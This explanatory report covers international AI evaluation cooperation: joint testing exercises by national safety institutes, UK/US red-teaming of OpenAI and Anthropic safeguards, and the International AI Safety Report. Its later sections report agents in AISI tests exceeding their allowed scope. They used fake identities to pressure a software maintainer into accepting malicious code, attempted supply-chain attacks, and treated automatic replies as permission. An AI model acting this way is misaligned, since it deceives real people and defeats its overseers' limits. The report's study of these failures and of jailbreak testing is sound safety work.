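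The thaw probably made the joint work possible, and the joint work gave both governments a tested procedure they could defend to sceptics at home. Nobody can know whether the Senate would have consented without it.

Cooperation gave American researchers measurements that they could not have made from outside the Soviet Union. It did not produce the main insight, because American scientists had discovered the bias in the early 1970s without Soviet help. The new measurements also helped reinterpret old tests, since a better estimate of the bias applies to every past recording of a test at the same site.

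### Weapon locks and a shared institute

Two other Cold War cases involved less checking. American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s American officials disclosed the basic idea, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it, but kept the detailed designs secret. Better Soviet locks would make Americans safer too, by reducing the chance that a rogue officer or a thief could use a Soviet weapon. But the disclosure did not let Americans inspect Soviet weapons, so the public still could not tell from it whether the Soviet Union had fitted good locks, or any at all.

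In 1972, the American and Soviet academies of sciences helped found the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, where scientists from both blocs studied problems such as energy and pollution. They built a computer model called RAINS, which estimated how sulphur emissions from each European country contributed to acid rain elsewhere. Governments later used it to negotiate the cuts in a 1994 treaty on sulphur. Because they shared a model, they could discuss who should cut emissions without first disputing whose calculations to use.

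IIASA's history also shows how vulnerable such work is to politics. The Reagan administration withdrew American government support in 1982, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had to take over the country's membership. The sulphur treaty came after the Cold War ended, so better East-West relations may have helped here too.

### Which AI claims could rivals check in this way?

AI safety is much harder to measure than the yield of a nuclear test, which was itself difficult to check. A yield is one physical quantity, and the treaty set a limit on it in kilotons. Scientists could also test a seismic estimate against a more direct method, such as analysing the radioactive debris, which is accurate to about 10%. Nothing comparable exists for a model's safety, which depends on what people ask the model to do, which tools it has and how it behaves when nobody is testing it. Models can also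 recognise some tests and may behave differently during them, a problem that scientists did not face when measuring seismic waves through the rock under Semipalatinsk.

The AI claim most like a nuclear test's yield is the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. A rough estimate needs only the number of chips, their speed, how much of that speed the developer actually used, and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. The total can have legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

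An outsider might estimate the number of chips from a data centre's electricity use, much as seismologists estimated yields from far away. This method could also be biased. If the developer achieved only 20% of the chips' top speed and the outsider assumed 40%, the outsider's estimate of the computing done would be twice the true figure. A similar remedy could be for each country to carry out one training run of known size while the other's engineers measured it. They would still need a way to find undeclared computing done elsewhere, just as CORRTEX could not detect secret nuclear tests.

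Rivals might also be able to check whether a company is selling the same model that testers examined. A short digital fingerprint computed from the model's files would change if anyone altered them. Inspectors would need to confirm that the fingerprint came from the model in use, but they would not have to judge whether the model was safe.

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the more suitable areas for cooperation between rivals, though inspecting a data centre could expose secrets. Nuclear scientists faced the same problem, because analysing a bomb's debris might have revealed its design, and they used methods that revealed less. But even a perfect measurement of computing would show little about what a model can do. A minister could use it to assure the public that a developer had stayed under an agreed computing limit, but would need other evidence to say that the model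 was safe.

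## Joint testing by national AI safety institutes

The Network's members got different results when they measured the same thing in their first joint test, which they ran shortly before the founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten members are the AI safety institutes, or equivalent offices, of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

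The Network ran three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. Each time, the members said they mainly wanted to learn how to test models together and were not aiming for safety results. British and American testing of new models before release is separate from these exercises.

### The pilot and the faulty arithmetic score

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that their experts met weekly and ran three public tests on the model. They knew that two of the tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but easy tests are good enough for comparing testing methods.

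One of the easy tests, GSM8K, consists of school arithmetic word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American test and 94.8% in the British one, but only 89.9% in Singapore's, even though Singapore used the same eight examples as the Americans.

To find the cause, the three teams shared their code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings, the parser and the limit on reply length. The parser, the code that picks the final answer out of the model's reply, can mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes it in an unexpected format. The length limit can cut the model off before it reaches its answer. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

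The model's apparent error rate in Singapore therefore fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, which means that about six in ten of its apparent mistakes came from the test rather than the model. A gap of 1.6 points remained between the British and American scores, perhaps partly because the British used different worked examples.

The teams tested the model separately before comparing results, so the pilot shows what a second institute can add. A score of 89.9% is plausible on its own, and Singapore's team might well have accepted it. Comparing it with the developer's own score could also have worked and would have been simpler, since developers often publish scores on well-known tests and a large gap would have been a warning. But nobody publishes scores on a secret test of weapons knowledge, so a second institute would be more valuable for that kind of test.

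The reading test, SQuAD 2.0, asks questions about a passage. Some have no answer in the passage, to see whether the model will make one up. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's words that belong in the right answer) with recall (the share of the right answer's words that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the right answer is "Baltic Sea" and the model writes "cold Baltic Sea", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

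The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's institute added four examples to basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5. The American institute spent extra time writing detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. None of the institutes had made a mistake. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score closer to the best the model can do. But if a government had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only the American test.

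The US institute alone ran the last test, which covered general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, so the test itself may have caused some of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, had one strand on languages and another on cyberattacks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the language strand, which first appeared in June 2025. The institutes translated 699 English prompts, in whole or in part, into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Most were designed to get a model to help with crime, intellectual property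 theft or invasions of privacy. Others were designed to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards.

Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model classified each answer as acceptable or not, and people from the institute responsible for each language then judged the same answers.

The human judges accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English level. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. English did worse than expected on privacy, scoring 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

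The automated judge disagreed with the human judges in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but in under 5% in four of the ten languages. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man at a given address. The model explained what the test would need and advised him to consult a lawyer. The automated judge accepted this answer because it was factual and came with a warning, but the human judge rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. In most disagreements, the automated judge similarly missed harmful content that came after a warning.

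Disagreement on this scale can be larger than the difference the test is supposed to measure. A judge that is wrong about nearly a fifth of the Japanese answers could create a false 15-point gap between Japanese and English or hide a real one.

The human judging was also imperfect, since most languages had only a few judges and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Canadian reviewers also found that some prompts didn't work as tests under Canadian law. One was meant to get a model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, and the rest to the reviewers' judgement.

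Cooperation was probably the easier way to find the automated judge's errors, because the members already had speakers of all ten languages. A rich institute could have hired those speakers and found the errors on its own.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also describes the cyberattack strand. Britain ran 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean and 13,000 shorter prompts in French, each ten times. This time the members had agreed on prompts and software before they began. They said this saved time compared with the pilot, when they had spent time reconciling their results, but they did not say how much.

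### Agents that failed in more than one way

By July 2025 the members had moved on to testing agents, AI systems that plan and use tools such as email or a web browser to complete a task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls this the Network's largest exercise, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Most of these were translations. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 156 tasks in each language. With so few tasks, a score of 40% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so small differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

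The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The rest were innocent requests that a careless agent could handle badly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

On average one model passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by not getting its tools to work, so the pass rate does not measure safety alone. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A more competent agent might score better without being any less likely to attempt fraud.

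Two automated judges disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. They were usually too lenient, though both were stricter than the human reviewers in Mandarin. In one task, the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the automated judges classed the request as harmless. If all the disagreements had been lenient, a judge that disagreed in 28% of cases would have raised the pass rate from a true 23% to 51%.

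Some agents also noticed that the tools were fake. One made up an identity and filled in an application for a US Social Security number, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It is hard to know whether that agent would have done the same with a real form.

Based on what they learned in the previous round, the members used two automated judges instead of one. They also kept the automated verdicts off the human reviewers' main score sheet, because reviewers who see a verdict may be tempted to agree with it. The French institute tested simpler instructions for the judges. The Korean institute varied one model's temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its answers, and found no significant effect on safety.

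### How much the settings mattered in hacking tests

In the cybersecurity strand, the British, Australian and EU offices ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. The settings mattered less than they had expected, and none mattered nearly as much as the choice of tasks. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. A higher temperature did make one model perform worse, but it was Model E according to Seah and colleagues and Model F according to UK AISI's summary.

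The British institute concluded that testers should try out settings on a few tasks before a full run. They should also check that every task can be solved, because the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Finally, they should set the limit on how much text a model may process high enough that raising it further makes little difference.

One of the models reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process) in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder tasks. Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes, because the model had been using its tokens on approaches that didn't work. UK AISI warned that more capable models might make better use of a higher limit, and the Network's later guidance refers to British research in which higher limits raised success rates in cyber tasks. Testers may therefore need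 to recheck the right limit for each new generation of models.

Repeating the tests also mattered. On 45 of the 79 easier tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Testers who ran each task only once would have missed some of what the model could do, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

These exercises improved the members' methods within nine months, which is good evidence that cooperation helped their research. The exercises produced fewer discoveries. Vij et al. and Seah et al. both say several of their main findings matched what the field already believed, for example that safeguards are weaker outside English and that automated judges are less reliable than people.

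### Where the American institute was

The American institute helped lead the pilot, but the full reports of the second and third exercises do not list it as a participant. The United States did take part in the second exercise, though apparently not in the language strand. The Network's February 2025 summary includes it among the members that contributed input and analysis to the cybersecurity strand. Vij and colleagues cover only the language strand, as does *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which also omits the United States.

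The United States' absence from the third exercise is harder to explain. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten participating countries, but Seah and colleagues list nine participants, without the United States, and give no reason for its absence. The hacking tests did use software that the American institute had written.

A change in priorities may have played a part. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the institute to develop guidelines on AI security and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". But NIST does not link Lutnick's instructions to the July exercise, and the United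 States was still in the Network in December 2025, when it hosted the meeting in San Diego.

### Who had control of the tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, criticise how the Network divided the work. They examined every member's published role in all three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Other members often supplied translations, test questions or judgements on the answers.

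Adan and colleagues' main example is Kenya, which they argue gained a say in what to test but not the means to run a test itself. In the second exercise, Kenya's institute annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore's institute ran those tasks and designed the scoring, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

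Adan and colleagues also point out that the automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member, and Kenya had little control over the scoring, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little power to correct them. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the division of work caused the errors, because models generally have less training data in such languages, which could also explain the errors.

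Poverty cannot fully explain the division either, since Canada is wealthy and there is no record of it running a model. Both countries may have chosen to specialise, or the reports may have left out some of their work.

Before this criticism appeared, UK AISI had explained that the members divided up the analysis in the cybersecurity strand to make good use of their resources. There is also a scientific argument for letting one institute run most of the tests. If nine institutes had each used their own set-up, they could have repeated the problem from the pilot.

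That is a good defence if the aim is to develop methods, but a weaker one if the public is supposed to treat the result as the independent view of nine governments. In the second exercise, Australia and Japan did rerun the tests in Mandarin and Japanese, on slightly different computer set-ups. This was a useful check on Singapore's computers, but it could not reveal a flaw in the questions or settings, because all three countries used the same ones.

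Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models, to lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring, and to keep the data and tools afterwards. This would probably make the exercises slower and more expensive. But more countries would then be able to check a claim themselves, which matters more for public assurance than the number of countries named on a report.

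### A new name and the first guidance

At its San Diego meeting in December 2025, the Network replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". DSIT, the British government department that announced the change, said the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the Network's coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name fits the joint exercises fairly well, since they had always been mainly about measurement.

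In February 2026 the members published eight principles. According to AISI, they agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe it well enough for others to repeat, look for faults in the transcripts and report how uncertain the results are. They also wanted non-specialists to be able to understand the main findings. They had not settled whether every test should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm, or how to test a whole AI product and not just the model inside it. The American institute had missed the third exercise but evidently still had influence, since NIST said that the agreement reflected much of the institute's work, including recently released draft guidance.

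The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which followed in July, is guidance for outside evaluators who use existing tests and mark the answers with software. It warns them against adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, since this can inflate the result. It suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest unseen until the end.

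Much of the other advice would have helped in the earlier exercises. Evaluators should start with a small run, keep full logs, compare automated verdicts with human ones on a sample of answers, and compare early results with the developer's published scores.

But the guidance mostly concerns what a model is able to do. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, the main subject of the second exercise, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, the subject of the third. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, studies of whether it helps people do dangerous things, and advice on interpreting results. AISI says the members will work on agents next, and several members have published articles on the unsettled questions, including one from Singapore on testing whole products.

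The guidance took 20 months, which is slow by the Network's standards. The Network completed the pilot in about two months and two more exercises within the following eight. The guidance came a year after the exercise on agents and dealt mostly with a simpler kind of test, and outside evaluators already had much of the advice from NIST's draft. The Network did have to get ten members to agree, and it went from principles to detailed guidance in about five months. Even so, the joint exercises probably did more to speed up research than the guidance has. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published exercise after the third.

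### What the public can conclude

The exercises do not show that any particular model is safe. In February 2025 the members warned against taking their results as a sign that a system was unsafe or fit for release. They also identified the models by letter instead of by name. The second report shows that one of the two models did worse, but not whether it was Mistral Large or Gemma 2. This makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the developer later fixed the problem.

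If a minister says that an evaluation followed the Network's guidance, the public learns something about how carefully the testers worked, but not whether the model did well or whether the test had anything to do with safety. The guidance does not certify anyone. None of the three exercises measured whether people trusted AI more, or whether they had good reason to.

Still, the work can help journalists and members of parliament question an official claim. They could ask what settings the testers used, whether people checked the automated marking, and how uncertain the score is. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry ministry (ISED) published for the Canadian institute, shows why uncertainty matters. If a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. If a minister announces that a new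 model scored 87% when the old one scored 83%, the difference may be due to chance.

The Canadian institute also suggests that when results are too dangerous to publish, evaluators share some of them with trusted bodies, such as the Network's members. A foreign institute could then examine a test the public can't see and say openly whether it agrees with the result. That would give people a better reason to believe a government's claim than a shared guidance document does, provided the foreign institute could run the test itself and was free to disagree.

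## British and American testing of new models

AISI, the British institute, has tested some of the most powerful American models before their release. In this arrangement, unlike in the Network's joint exercises, a foreign government body runs its own tests and names the model in the results it publishes. But AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees.

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. On 1 April 2024 the ministers responsible, Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum on how the institutes would work together. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model, do research together and consider exchanging staff. They also intended to share information, as far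 as national laws and contracts allowed. Contracts could limit this sharing considerably, because a company might give one institute access to a model on terms that stop it from telling the other what it found.

The ministers promised both faster research and greater safety. In the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, Raimondo said the partnership would "accelerate both of our Institutes' work" and lay the groundwork for keeping AI safe. Donelan told MPs it would help with "ensuring the safe development and use of advanced AI", according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). These aims were too broad for anyone to check whether the institutes had met them. Within eight months, the institutes had kept the more specific promise of a joint test by testing Llama 3.1 with Singapore.

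### The first tests of unreleased models

In late 2024 the two institutes also tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the Claude tests covered biology, cyber, software and safety. The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", and the only biology results they shared were American. Dividing the work this way saves effort, but it would not have caught an error like Singapore's faulty arithmetic score.

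The institutes published both sets of results after the models were released. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and the findings followed 13 days later. The tests may have helped the companies before release, but people deciding on the first day whether to use the models could not read the institutes' reports.

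### Finding and fixing weak safeguards

In 2025 the institutes looked for weaknesses in both companies' safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the best account of how quickly a company fixed the weaknesses.

In July the American institute, by then called CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. It found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers' attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI had early access to the product, but it seems to have found the flaws after the release, so users were at some risk until the fix.

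The flaws could easily have gone unfixed. According to OpenAI, CAISI's testers thought at first that an attacker could not exploit them, and changed their minds only after more work. The security news site CyberScoop instead attributes the initial mistake to OpenAI's engineers. If CyberScoop is right, OpenAI might not have fixed the flaws without outside testers.

AISI instead tried, from May to August 2025, to get around the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping anyone make biological weapons. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or by retraining the software that monitors for misuse. OpenAI did not say how long these fixes took.

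AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. Its testers could still find ways around them, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker first.

Both institutes also tested safeguards for Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). One was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the underlying problem instead of blocking only that attack.

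British testers found defects that an American company's staff had missed, and the company then fixed at least some of them, which is good evidence that cross-border testing can make products safer. There is weaker evidence that the partnership between the two institutes helped. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that CAISI worked in partnership with AISI. But in OpenAI's account the institutes worked on separate problems, so CAISI might have found the same flaws in ChatGPT Agent without AISI. Anthropic does not say which institute found what.

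The companies wrote these accounts, and they had a reason to choose flaws they had already fixed. Other testers might also have found some of the same weaknesses, since OpenAI says its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. Even after these improvements, AISI announced in February 2026 an automated technique that could get past the best-defended systems.

### Simulated cyberattacks in 2026

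AISI's most striking results in 2026 were about hacking. In the spring it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that recent progress was not limited to one family of models.

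AISI then built a harder simulation, called Zero Energy, of the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network whose designers had deliberately left no way in. An American security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI gave the models the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems and left them to work out how.

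GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These results do not show that a customer could use either model to break into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network, some of its protections were off, and its software lacked recent updates. AISI's mistake in setting up the network also gave the models a better starting position than intended. But the models might have done better with a larger budget or a human expert guiding them.

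Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he still told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The government was using its test results to warn people, which requires less evidence than reassuring them, because one successful attack in a realistic test is reason enough to improve security. Even a hundred failed attacks might only mean that the testers hadn't tried hard enough.

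### When AISI's tests reached real people

In July 2026 AISI's testing caused a security incident. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having agents based on seven models try to break into them, 122 times in total. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source software project, and they stopped all the runs within about an hour.

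AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also tried to persuade strangers to run malicious code, and one left public messages for other agents, which later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that several of the attempts came close to succeeding.

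Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must have been responsible for the other nine, about one in five of the 43 runs it took part in. This rate is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere, because some agents reused earlier agents' accounts and instructions rather than starting afresh.

AISI's set-up was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not complete the task without breaking the rules. OpenAI (2026) notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. Still, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task within the rules. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

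AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that could block bad actions as they happened, and checks that every task was solvable. It also planned an independent review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said in its August account of separate incidents that it would also study the Mythos 5 transcripts.

The incident quickly led AISI to test GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour before OpenAI released the model on 3 September. This time, language models simulated the whole setting, including the internet and the people on it, so the agent could not harm anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack means tampering with software that other people will later install. GPT-6 Astra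 completed one in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Clearer instructions did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on other targets after AISI told it that only certain local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic.

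GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the setting was simulated. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's safeguards designed to block such attacks. The test was modelled on earlier incidents, so it could easily miss new kinds of misbehaviour, and AISI called finding these an "urgent and open technical question". But AISI went from discovering a problem to testing an unreleased model for it in just over five weeks, far quicker than the Network's work on its guidance, though AISI needed only OpenAI's permission and didn't have to negotiate with nine other members.

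### Access depends on the companies

The companies give both institutes access voluntarily. AISI has research agreements with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, Microsoft. The British government also has broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere. AISI says each of these includes a commitment to work with the institute.

The access companies give testers has varied. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about an earlier version of that model, noted that DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were giving government testers models with safeguards removed, prototypes of new safeguards and internal documents. Anthropic also showed testers how its misuse detectors scored each attempt, which let them improve their attacks more quickly. Ordinary attackers would not have this help and would have found some of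 the same weaknesses very hard to discover.

Time is another limit. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that a long collaboration is more useful than a single test, because outsiders need time to learn how a complex system works. That seems right, and it suggests that a short test before release can miss problems that testers would find after several months.

The July incident may also make companies more cautious. OpenAI said it would review how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, though it wanted to keep outside testing rigorous. Some tightening is clearly justified when an agent has tried to deceive real people, but the company that wants to sell the model would still decide how thoroughly outsiders could test it.

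AISI does not need permission to test models that anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. AISI also estimated that two other open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this short, fixing a closed model's safeguards will help for only a few months before people can get similar abilities from an open model, whose safeguards they can remove.

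### What the tests changed

The institutes' findings have changed what companies released. OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards while AISI was testing them, before and during the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Cases where the findings delayed a release are much harder to find. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after AISI had tested it. *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections because the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. But OpenAI says it reached that conclusion through its own investigation.

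These tests can therefore give the public only limited assurance. AISI does not certify models as safe and cannot stop a company from releasing one. It has also concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available, as it explained in October 2024, so its findings may not reveal much about the many weaker models people use. A test with the safeguards off is important if someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards, but it doesn't show what a paying customer can make the model do. To find that out, a minister would need tests of the safeguards themselves, like those of 2025, repeated when the product changed.

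OpenAI argues that outside testing "builds accountability and trust" in its systems, and the UK government says it publishes AISI's evidence partly to build trust. AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra were both unflattering, which counts against the worry that testers will go easy on a company because they depend on it for their next invitation. AISI also published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes, which makes its other findings easier to believe. But the public can't see what the institutes agreed not to publish, and AISI's account of GPT-6 Astra appeared 25 days after the model's release.

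AISI's set-up errors also show how the British-American partnership could be more useful. In July a mistake in the instructions made a task look impossible, and in the Zero Energy test a mistake in the network made the task easier. If CAISI ran AISI's hardest tests on its own computers before AISI published the results, it might catch errors like these. The institutes' joint work on Kimi K3 suggests that they can still cooperate closely enough to do this, at least for models that both can test without a company's permission.

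## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel

Tests of individual models give governments a lot of separate results, many of which are hard for ministers to interpret. Two international groups of scientists try to summarize what the research as a whole supports, without doing experiments of their own. One writes the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which began in Britain, and the other is a United Nations panel.

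### Who writes the Report

The Report began with the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments called for a shared summary of the evidence. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work. AISI hosts the secretariat, and Britain will keep providing one until the participating countries agree on a long-term international host, according to the UK government (2025).

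Bengio's team released an interim version of the Report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that more than 30 people wrote the second edition, drawing on a wider group of over 100 experts. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior academics, companies, campaign groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gave only technical feedback and does not endorse any policy, and the Report makes no policy recommendations.

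Although many countries are involved, their governments have limited control over the text. Under the rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio had the final say on its scope, writers and wording. He and the secretariat had to seek agreement among the panel's members. If that failed, he decided, and members who still disagreed could record their views in a footnote or an appendix.

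No government can therefore veto a finding that embarrasses it. But a government that nominates an adviser has not agreed to the findings, which are those of Bengio's team. The Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

Companies also review drafts, and reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They know things about their models that outsiders don't, but they also care how the Report describes their products. The writers decide which of the companies' comments to accept.

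### A disagreement over losing control

Scientists have long disagreed about whether society could lose control of advanced AI. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) stated that researchers debated how likely this was. They often disagreed because they had different expectations of how quickly AI would improve, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those measures would work. The report's contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on "several questions, minor and major", and they included a separate section for differing views.

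In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an early 2026 interview about the second edition, Bengio said that several concerns had been only theoretical until the previous year, when some leading models began to show early signs of deception and cheating. In July the UN panel, which he co-chairs, warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

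The 2024 statement was about how likely a loss of control is, while the 2026 warning was about whether anyone has a proven way to prevent it, so together they don't show that the debate ended in agreement. A scientist who puts the chance at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in three can both accept that nobody can rule it out. A large group can often agree more easily on a claim like that. The claim is well supported, but it leaves out the probability, which policymakers would most like to know.

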